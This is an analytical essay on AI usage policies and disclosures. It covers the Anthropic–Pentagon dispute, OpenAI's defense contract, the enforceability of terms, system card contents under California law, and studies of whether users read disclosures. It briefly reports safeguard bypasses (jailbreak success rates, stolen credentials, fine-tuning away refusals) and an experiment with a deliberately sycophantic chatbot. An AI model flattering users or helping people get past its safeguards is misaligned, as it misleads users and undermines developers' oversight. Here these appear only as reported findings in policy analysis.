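Anthropic's public policy restricted surveillance, tracking and profiling, and banned the development of weapons. In June 2024 the company announced that it might relax the policy for selected government agencies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis, but said it would keep its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's version also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited two uses,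 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The public policy alone gave readers a poor idea of what the military could do with Claude, and the 2024 announcement would have helped them only a little.

In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the last two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke a law to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

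President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

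Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A more reliable model could make that argument obsolete. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, which would remain true however reliable the model became. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding values, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

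The department mainly argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. One official said Anthropic had proposed that commanders call the company in real time to ask for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

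This is a good reason to buy from someone else. The department also needed to show a security risk to justify the designation, and for that it relied on the possibility that Anthropic would build its written rules into the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer warned judges in May about "red line" restrictions in the software that officials might not know about.

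Two courts disagreed about that risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what a 2010 procurement law allowed. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin also noted that a senior official had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the final order blocked the punitive measures but left the department free to choose another supplier.

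The department had also used a second law, from 2018, under which challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In September that court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority held that officials had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

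Lin seems to have the better argument on the facts. The government was discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic during the same months, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. But the fear of hidden refusals had some basis, since the CDC had encountered unexpected refusals from the commercial version a year earlier. A statement of which restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude Gov and which existed only in writing would have addressed that fear more directly than anything in the usage policy, provided the department could test it.

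The department can still keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work, because the September ruling stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to do so. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour.

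Keeping the two restrictions was expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Few developers will ever give such strong evidence that they are serious about a restriction. The public learned the details mostly from the lawsuit, and SB 53 would not clearly have required Anthropic to publish them.

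### What OpenAI disclosed about its own agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's public policy already required the company's approval for national security work, so outsiders knew that such agreements were possible but not what they would allow.

OpenAI then published more than the policy required. It described three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also quoted part of the contract, which lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes. The quoted limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence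 agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change.

The summary sounds stricter than the contract. "No directing of autonomous weapons" implies a complete ban, but the clause OpenAI quoted allows uses that existing rules permit without human control. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at the time of the agreement, even if the government later relaxes them. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud service with its own safeguards, and keep its cleared staff involved. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the same customer, so his criticism should be read with some caution. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract.

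Even so, the excerpts were useful. Critics used them to find the gap between the summary and the clause within days, and OpenAI changed the contract. Critics could not have found that gap from a usage policy that said only "with our approval".

### Whether the terms are enforceable

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, argues that many of these terms would fail in a US court. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. But copyright protects human authorship, and an automated process produces both a model's weights and its output. If nobody owns a copyright in them, people may not need a licence to use them.

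A developer could instead sue for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley think federal copyright law may block some of these claims, because it can override state-law claims that work like a private copyright. They cite a 2024 case in which a federal court in California stopped the social network X from using its terms to prevent a company from copying public posts. They consider bans on training rival models especially weak. They noted that developers had not yet tried to enforce their terms in court.

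In the best-known precedent on the other side, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the terms on a disc of telephone listings even though copyright did not protect the listings, reasoning that a contract binds only those who agree to it. Other appeals courts have been less willing to accept this reasoning. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also argue that it is selling a service, and that customers must follow its rules whether or not anyone owns the output.

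Whether the terms are enforceable in court matters less for hosted models, because the developer can close accounts itself, though it has to find the right ones. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It responded with better detection and stricter account checks. Suing a company in another country over a false account would have been slow, and the terms might not have held up.

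In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had bypassed the safeguards on its OpenAI service, relying mainly on laws against hacking and similar conduct. The defendants had allegedly used stolen customer credentials, so Microsoft did not need to prove that anyone had agreed to a usage policy.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly because private rules can discourage research and competition, so they do not regret that the terms are weak. Leaving these decisions to legislatures is reasonable in the long term, but legislation is slow, and until it catches up, a developer's own rules may be the only ones that address a new kind of misuse.

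### Licences on downloadable weights

A developer that lets people download a model can't cut off a user's access or monitor how they use it. Anyone can copy the weights, adapt them and post the result under a new name, and people who repost models often drop the original terms. Someone who gets the model third- or fourth-hand may never have accepted the licence, so the developer would need to rely on copyright to enforce the terms against them. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in weights are therefore a much bigger problem for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

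In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's policy banned military uses. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. A few days later, it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The ban therefore made American contractors who respected licences wait for permission but did little to stop the Chinese researchers.

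OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss, the pair of downloadable models it released in August 2025. It used a standard open-source licence and a very short usage policy, in which it asks users to obey the law. It also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, although a skilled user can remove many of those refusals with further training. A developer that expects to enforce almost nothing loses little by writing a short policy, and a short policy at least doesn't lead readers to expect more protection than exists.

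### Terms of use as a defence

Developers have made more use of their terms when defending lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam's misuse of the product. It noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, banned use for self-harm and prohibited getting around safeguards. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability, in which it tells users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

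If OpenAI relies on its terms as a contract, they are a weak defence against this family. California law lets minors cancel most of their contracts and gives their heirs the same right if they die. The state's courts also generally refuse to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence. The terms are more useful as evidence that he used the product in a way OpenAI had forbidden, which could reduce its share of the blame.

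But a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable after writing a rule against it, as with the medical disclaimers in the previous section. The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI detected breaches of its rule and did not act on them. A jury might reasonably conclude that the company never treated the rule as a limit on what its product would do.

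Developers therefore have the same incentive to add restrictions they don't intend to enforce as they have to add disclaimers. Courts could weaken this incentive by asking what a developer did about breaches of a restriction before counting that restriction in the developer's favor.

### A restriction without enforcement data

Honest customers can learn from a published restriction what to avoid, and everyone is on notice that they could lose access for breaking it. The restriction also shows which uses the developer wants to be seen opposing. Readers can't infer from it that a prohibited use is rare, that the developer would notice it, or that anyone has ever lost an account over it.

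Anthropic says that its Safeguards Team uses detection and monitoring to enforce its usage policy, but this was not true of every deployment of Claude, because the company could not see the military's prompts. A restriction can be worded the same way whether the developer monitors the use closely, the model refuses it outright, or compliance depends entirely on the customer's honesty.

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating, next to each rule, whether they enforce it through training, monitoring or the contract alone, and whether any customers are exempt. They would have to be vague about some methods, because a detailed account of what triggers a review would help people evade it. A yearly count of suspended accounts carries less of that risk, but it can mislead. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses, so a developer that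 suspends more accounts may be making more mistakes. Publishing how many suspensions it reversed on appeal would help readers judge whether it is.

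## What developers have published

Recent system cards from xAI and Anthropic contain much of what California requires, but the information is often scattered, and the statements of intended use rule out very little. Three standards are useful for judging each disclosure. It is present if the developer has published it, findable if someone who doesn't know where it is can get to it, and informative if it could change what that person does. An email address on page 180 of a system card is present but hard to find. A statement that a model is "for everyday tasks" is uninformative even if it appears on page 1.

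### Seven entries in four cards

The first card in the table, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), came out about six weeks before the law took effect. The other three are xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Required entry | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
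|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Only inside a link to an older card | x.ai, page 2 | Only inside links to other pages | anthropic.com, on the cover |
| Contact | None in the card | Website and a press address, page 2 | None in the card | Link to a support page, page 12 |
| Release date | Date of the card | Date of the card | Date of the card | Date of the card |
| Languages | No list | Five named, plus "several dozen others", page 1 | No list | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language, page 11 |
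| Output | Not stated | Text, and images through a separate tool, page 1 | "Primarily" text-based, page 4 | Text only, page 11 |
| Intended uses | None | Everyday and professional tasks, page 1 | Coding, engineering, design and professional work, page 3 | "Available for general use", page 2 |
| Restrictions | None | Link to the usage policy, page 1 | Link to the usage policy and mention of other terms, page 4 | Link to the usage policy, page 12; vetting for the less restricted version, page 2 |

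Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its entries are probably much the same, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful differences between the opening section of the model's card and earlier versions.

Where the table shows a gap, the developer may have published the information elsewhere. xAI's Trust & Safety page, for example, invites people to get in touch about safety problems, and California lets a developer publish its transparency report separately from its system card. But someone who has only the Grok 4.5 card, perhaps because a supplier passed it on, has no address to write to. That could affect many people, because xAI lists Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint add-ins, the coding tool Cursor, and resellers such as Snowflake and Databricks among the ways to use the model.

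The cards show why a release date needs a label saying which event it refers to. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that the model was publicly available through its apps "as of writing". Readers can't tell from this whether xAI published the card on the day of release or later, which matters because California requires the report no later than deployment. Grok 4.5 was released first to programmers and Cursor users, and xAI planned to add it to its consumer apps "at a later date", so one date can't describe both events. The date on the card presumably refers to the first, which is also when California's duty begins.

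California asks developers to state a model's outputs, and xAI falls just short of doing so in the Grok 4.5 card. It lists the inputs as text and images, but says only that the model works mainly through text. Most readers will correctly infer that the model replies in text, but given California's requirement, the card should be clearer about outputs than inputs.

### Grok before and after the law

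The Grok 4.1 card is six pages long and consists mostly of safety tests. xAI reports how often the model complied with harmful requests, how often it lied under pressure and how much it knew about dangerous biology. The section titled "Transparency" covers only how the company trained the model. The card does not describe what Grok 4.1 is for, mention the usage policy or give a contact.

Five months later, the first page of the Grok 4.20 card had three new headings: "Supported languages", "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions". Under the last heading, xAI describes the model as a general-purpose assistant for tasks such as research, writing, coding and translation. It excludes "high-risk applications" that lack appropriate human oversight and expert validation, such as autonomous decisions in medicine, law and finance. It also requires all users, whether on an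 app or the API, to follow its usage policy.

The Grok 4.5 card is much longer, at 22 pages, but covers fewer of the seven entries. It drops the list of languages and the contact address. xAI also narrowed the exclusion slightly, from high-risk applications generally to autonomous high-stakes decisions only. If a nurse makes each decision using scores from the hospital triage tool discussed earlier, the tool is arguably still a high-risk application, so the April wording would call for expert validation. The July wording might not apply, because the tool doesn't decide anything by itself.

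### How much of the change the law explains

The law is probably the main reason for the new headings in April. They follow the last four of California's seven entries in order and almost word for word. "Output modalities" is a particularly strong clue, because it is an odd heading for a company to choose when the text beneath it also describes inputs. xAI had also renamed its safety rules from "Risk Management Framework" in November to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" by April, and the new name is very close to the term in the statute.

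Still, a before-and-after comparison of one company can't prove that the law caused the change, because other things happened in the same five months. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score, which may well have prompted it to improve its next card. The EU's documentation rules, which also cover intended tasks and usage policies, had applied to new models since August 2025. xAI also described Grok 4.1 as an update to earlier models, so it may have put less work into that card.

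Other developers published such information without any law requiring it. Meta's card for Llama 4, from April 2025, gave a release date, 12 supported languages, output types, intended uses, out-of-scope uses and directions for sending feedback. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, had a section on its usage policy. If xAI was catching up with its competitors, it might have added the same entries in 2026 without the law, although its use of California's wording would then be a coincidence.

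The Grok 4.5 card is harder to explain by the law alone, because two entries disappeared from the card between April and July while California's requirements stayed the same. xAI may have moved the entries to another page, or started from a new template, since it presents Grok 4.5 as the first of a family of models made with Cursor. It may also have decided that nobody would enforce the rule over a missing list of languages. The cards alone don't show which explanation is right.

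A better study would compare many cards from before and after January 2026, including cards from developers whose models are too small for the law to cover. If only the covered developers had added the entries, the law would be the likely cause. This design could still underestimate the law's effect, because small developers tend to copy the format of large ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes some of the necessary comparisons, setting one Anthropic card against four earlier ones and against cards from OpenAI and Google. However, it was meant to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to measure the effect of a law.

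### Two scores for the same company

Scores in studies of many developers depend heavily on what the studies count. In the index by Wan and colleagues, the average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

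The index has indicators on permitted uses and feedback channels, but its total score also covers training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. Companies were most secretive about those subjects, and California's seven entries don't cover them. A developer could therefore publish all seven entries and still score poorly. It is less likely, but possible, that a high-scoring company would leave out an entry, for example by being open about its data but forgetting to publish an address.

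*AI Transparency Atlas*, another study from December 2025, by Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, reached a very different result for xAI. It scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness and put xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%. Most other providers scored below 60%.

Both results can be right. The Atlas gives safety evaluations and critical risks a combined 45% of the total weight, so a developer that publishes many safety tests scores well. The Grok 4.1 card has plenty of safety tests and very little else. A researcher comparing the dangers of different models would prefer the Atlas score, but that 80% is badly misleading for a customer who wants to know what Grok 4.1 is for or a parent who wants to complain about it. None of these overall scores measures the three disclosures well, and it would be better to report each disclosure separately.

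### Finding the information

Developers use so many different headings that readers can't learn where to look. The Atlas team examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

The Fable 5.1 card shows how hard this information can be to find. Its table of contents lists sections up to page 210. Anthropic put the sentences on languages and output in a section called "Training data and process", after a description of the program that collects web pages, where few people would look to find out whether the model supports Tagalog. The contact link is easier to find because the table of contents has an entry for "Usage Policy and support", but the link is the last line of that section, after two paragraphs on legal compliance. The card gives more detail on languages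 much later, with results from two multilingual tests starting around page 199.

The Grok 4.20 card does better on languages, output, intended uses and restrictions, which it covers under three clear headings on the first page. But the contact address is at the end of a section called "Release process". A person with a complaint would probably have to read the whole introduction to find it, though this takes only a few minutes because the document is eight pages long.

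California could largely solve this by prescribing the seven headings, which would cost developers nothing, though New York's rule-making office could do it sooner.

Inconsistent headings are not much of an obstacle for software. A chatbot can search a 200-page document in seconds, and the Atlas team used language models to extract and score the documentation of all 50 models for less than $3. This helps researchers, regulators and anyone else who already has the system card. It does less for people who have never heard of system cards, who are the most likely to need a contact address.

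### Whether the information helps

The three xAI and Anthropic cards from 2026 describe intended uses, but too broadly to be much help to a customer deciding whether to use the model. xAI lists answering questions, reasoning, research, writing, coding, translation and creative work for Grok 4.20, which covers most of what people do with chatbots. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes both models as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". That shows where Anthropic thinks the models are strongest, but it doesn't identify any tasks, easy or hard, for which they are unsuitable.

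Test results can be much more useful than a statement of intended uses. xAI built Grok 4.5 for "professional workflows", among other things, which would encourage a bank that wants to automate customer service. Eleven pages into the model card, the bank would find a test in which models had to follow a bank's policies and leave its database in the correct state. Grok 4.5 succeeded in only 32.6% of cases, though this was the best result of the six models xAI compared. A developer could make its intended-use statement informative by putting such figures next to the uses they concern.

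xAI seems to agree in part. It says the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to set out the model's strengths and limitations in numbers, so that readers can see where it is most useful. This is a sensible approach for customers with technical staff. A small company might not know which of more than two dozen tests resembles its own work.

An entry can be present and still mislead, as xAI's does on languages. xAI lists Hindi among the major languages Grok 4.20 supports, but its main refusal test, which measures whether the model turns down harmful requests, covers only English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A company building a Hindi service learns that the model supports Hindi, but not whether its safeguards work in Hindi. The card also gives only one overall result, so the average could hide a weakness in one of the six tested languages.

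The Grok 4.1 card does not list supported languages, but in it xAI admits that earlier cards reported this test wrongly. The test set contained prompts in six languages, and a settings error meant that only the English ones counted. Readers of the earlier cards could not have known this. The admission is more useful to a developer outside the English-speaking world than the words "several dozen others".

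Meta gave "supported" a clearer meaning in the Llama 4 card. It had trained the model on about 200 languages but listed only 12 as supported. Use in any other language was out of scope unless a developer adapted the model and took responsibility for its safety. A Welsh-language publisher would know that it had to do both, because Welsh was not listed. Anthropic discloses that quality varies by language, but the publisher would have to check the test results or run its own trial to learn whether Welsh is one of the weak ones.

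### "Any legitimate use case"

xAI writes on page 3 of the Grok 4.5 card, "We do not restrict use of our model in any legitimate use case". On page 4, it makes all use subject to its usage policy, terms of service and the law.

These statements can be consistent if xAI counts any use it forbids as illegitimate. But then the first statement is uninformative, since any developer could say the same about any set of rules. If "legitimate" instead means lawful, the statement is much stronger and probably false, because the usage policy xAI adopted in January 2025 bans high-stakes automated decisions about people, some of which are legal.

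The card also understates that ban. It describes the model as "not intended" for autonomous high-stakes decisions without oversight, which sounds like advice, but the policy prohibits them. A customer who read only the card could break the policy without realising it and lose access.

xAI adds that it does not "reserve certain use cases of our model as uncompetitive". This appears to be a criticism of developers that forbid customers to build rival products. Yet xAI's own terms have banned the use of its output to train rival models. If that ban still applies, an AI start-up should trust the terms over the card.

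The test results later in the card are more helpful than these slogans. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in xAI's broad test, and with 0.73% when people used known tricks to get around its safeguards. xAI ran the tests itself and chose the requests, so the rates in daily use could be higher. Readers can still learn from the figures that xAI has trained the model to refuse some requests, which "we do not restrict" could easily lead them to doubt.

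Anthropic explains its restrictions better by describing how two versions of one model differ. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer of those blocks, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's safeguards will also block some harmless requests, but says that anyone may use the model to look for security flaws in source code.

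A security researcher can use this information to choose Fable for code review, plan for some interruptions in other work, and consider applying for Mythos. The access programme also gives a narrower statement of purpose than the launch slogan. For the 5.2 versions, Anthropic invites applications from organisations with "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research", which excludes most people. "Beneficial" leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, but applicants at least get an answer.

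### Keeping track of revisions

A system card can become inaccurate after release, so some developers now add a change log, a dated list of corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gained one two days after publication. Most of the changes were small, such as fixes to model names on charts and to British spellings. In a more important entry, Anthropic disclosed that the previous version of the card had described an initial version of a safeguard on AI development work. Without the log, customers who read the card on the first day would have had no reason to reread it.

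OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a similar log. Six days after publication, OpenAI recorded that it had clarified how its alignment tests relate to the model's training. It also expanded its discussion of the tests' limits, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The log matters more for a web page than for a PDF that people download and keep, because a web page is easy to change without anyone noticing.

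*Silent Revision* (September 2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. California's 30-day rule for disclosing framework changes doesn't cover the seven entries, so the change logs on system cards go beyond what the law requires.

A log on the card can miss changes to use restrictions, because Anthropic and xAI link to their usage policies instead of copying the rules into the card. If either company rewrites its policy, the card stays the same and the change doesn't appear in the log. A customer who wanted to know which rules applied in April would need an archived copy of the policy. Developers could fix this by attaching the version in force on the release date and linking to the current one beside it.

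## Whether the disclosures change what users do

No published experiment appears to have tested whether California's three disclosures change how people use frontier models. The nearest evidence comes from model cards for smaller models, labels on chatbots, and older research on contracts, privacy notices and restaurant inspections. Most of it suggests that ordinary users will rarely read a transparency report. Companies that build on a model have more reason to read one, but there is less research on whether they do.

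### Five steps and an invented example

For a disclosure to help users, they have to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it, and then the developer has to respond. Some users drop out at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose 10,000 people use a model to translate medicine leaflets into a language it handles badly, and the developer discloses the weakness in its transparency report. The figures in this table are invented.

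| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the report | 60% | 6,000 |
| Read the relevant part | 50% | 3,000 |
| Understand that it applies to them | 70% | 2,100 |
| Complain to the developer | 50% | 1,050 |
| Get a useful response | 40% | 420 |

At least 40% of people get past each step, yet only about 4% get past all five.

The multiplication leaves out some benefits. The 2,100 people who understand the warning can switch to another tool, whatever the developer does. And if the developer improves the model after 1,050 complaints, thousands of people who never read the report benefit too. The informed-minority hypothesis in economics makes a similar point about contracts: in a competitive market, a few careful buyers can be enough to stop a seller from offering everyone bad terms. Disclosures can therefore work even when few users read them, as long as there are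 enough readers for the developer to care about losing them.

### Detailed model cards and downloads

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report the closest thing to a direct test, an experiment, in *What's documented in AI?* They first analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% of the site's models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. These figures don't show that cards attract users, because the developer of a popular model has more reason to write one.

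Few cards gave readers much help deciding when not to use a model. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations. Among the sections on uses, 58% described what the model was for, but only 8% covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

For the experiment, the team chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one. One team member, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. The team then compared weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models as a control group.

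They uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart and got conflicting results. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% on average (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why only one batch showed an effect. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference, and it would be unwise to rely on the 29%.

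Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a disclosure works. An honest account of a model's weaknesses should deter some people, so a successful card might reduce downloads. The experiment can show that documentation attracts users, but not that they chose more suitable models or avoided harmful uses. It also compared a detailed card with almost no documentation. Frontier developers already publish long system cards, so adding a contact address to one is a much smaller change than the one the experiment tested.

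### Licence terms that disappear

Use restrictions can also get lost before they reach the person using the model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's licence terms survive when programmers build it into an application. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that used any of about 9,000 popular models, and checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it. This gave them 362,424 model-application pairs whose licences they could compare.

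In 35.5% of the pairs, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, often with restrictions on use, and the programmer had released the application under a standard licence that allows almost anything. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with such AI licences kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under two older sets of rules, the rate is 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that those rules miss the use restrictions in AI licences. Without conflicts involving AI licences, their own rate drops to about 5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether an application has to pass those restrictions on.

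They think it does, because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. But many programs on GitHub use a line of code to download the model from Hugging Face instead of including it, and the person running the program can still look up the licence there. It is debatable whether publishing that line counts as distributing the model, so 35.5% may well overstate the rate of actual breaches.

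The study also compares licences and doesn't measure what users do. A programmer can drop a ban on military use from a recipe app's licence without anyone using the app for military purposes. But the 0.4% figure suggests that people who get the application are very unlikely to learn about the model's restrictions from the application's licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar pattern at an earlier stage, when people adapt a model and post their own version. They tend to replace a restrictive licence with a more permissive one.

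Much of this looks like carelessness, since Jewitt and colleagues estimate that programmers could have avoided 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence. The developer can still face serious legal consequences. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have been sceptical of terms that people can reach only through a link and were given no real notice of, so a restriction that doesn't reach the final user may not bind them.

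Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of GitHub projects using hosted models also have permissive licences, but this matters less because those programmers accepted the developer's terms directly when they opened an account.

### Labels in the chat window

Experiments with chatbot users have mostly tested short labels shown before or during a conversation. Users are far more likely to see these than a system card. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) notes that existing security and privacy disclosures are largely not aimed at consumers.

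*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group first saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, another saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. This is the most encouraging result for disclosure among the chatbot experiments, probably partly because the disclosure told people something new. Even in the control group, 98% knew they were talking to an AI, so the AI label gave people little new information.

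Most people remembered what they had seen, with 97.8% recalling the AI label and 79.1% recalling the disclosure of intent. But 29.5% of the control group reported seeing an AI label when there was none. A survey that simply asks users whether they have seen a disclosure could therefore greatly overstate how many have.

People can understand a warning and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw a permanent banner above the chat warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

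Labels on AI-written text have had similarly weak effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make arguments about public policy less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on the British public in which a label on a news article made readers think the article was less accurate but had limited other effects.

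*The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer, or take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. If that is right, a health chatbot that repeats "not intended for diagnosis" under every answer could reassure some of the users the disclaimer is meant to warn.

All these labels were a few words long and appeared on the screen people were viewing. A transparency report is on a separate page, and chatbot users seldom seem to read such pages. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people about using general chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies. One said they had no time and "probably wouldn't notice anything suspicious anyway".

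People who don't read the policy often guess what is in it. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed people who use ChatGPT at work and found that 84% assumed OpenAI ensures the security of its online communication channels. OpenAI may well do so, but its privacy policies don't explicitly promise it.

### Contracts and privacy notices

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) measured reading more directly. It tested the informed-minority hypothesis by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If two in 1,000 people read the report in the invented example and the later shares stayed the same, there would be about three people left instead of 420.

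That minority of readers is probably too small to keep a seller honest. Bakos and colleagues also concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, not finding them. A more prominent link to a usage policy would help people who are already looking for it but probably wouldn't lead many others to read it.

The share of people who open terms or privacy policies varies with the setting. A technical report by the Behavioural Insights Team for the UK government cites estimates ranging from under 1% to about 20%. Even at the highest estimate, most people do not open these documents, and those who do may not read them.

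Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. The terms included clauses about sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed them.

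*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplifying a privacy notice had little or no effect on whether people understood it, what rights they expected to have or how much they were willing to reveal. The experiment used a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people have good reason to care about privacy. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same notice, ranging from cluttered to very clear, or a blank screen if they were in the control group.

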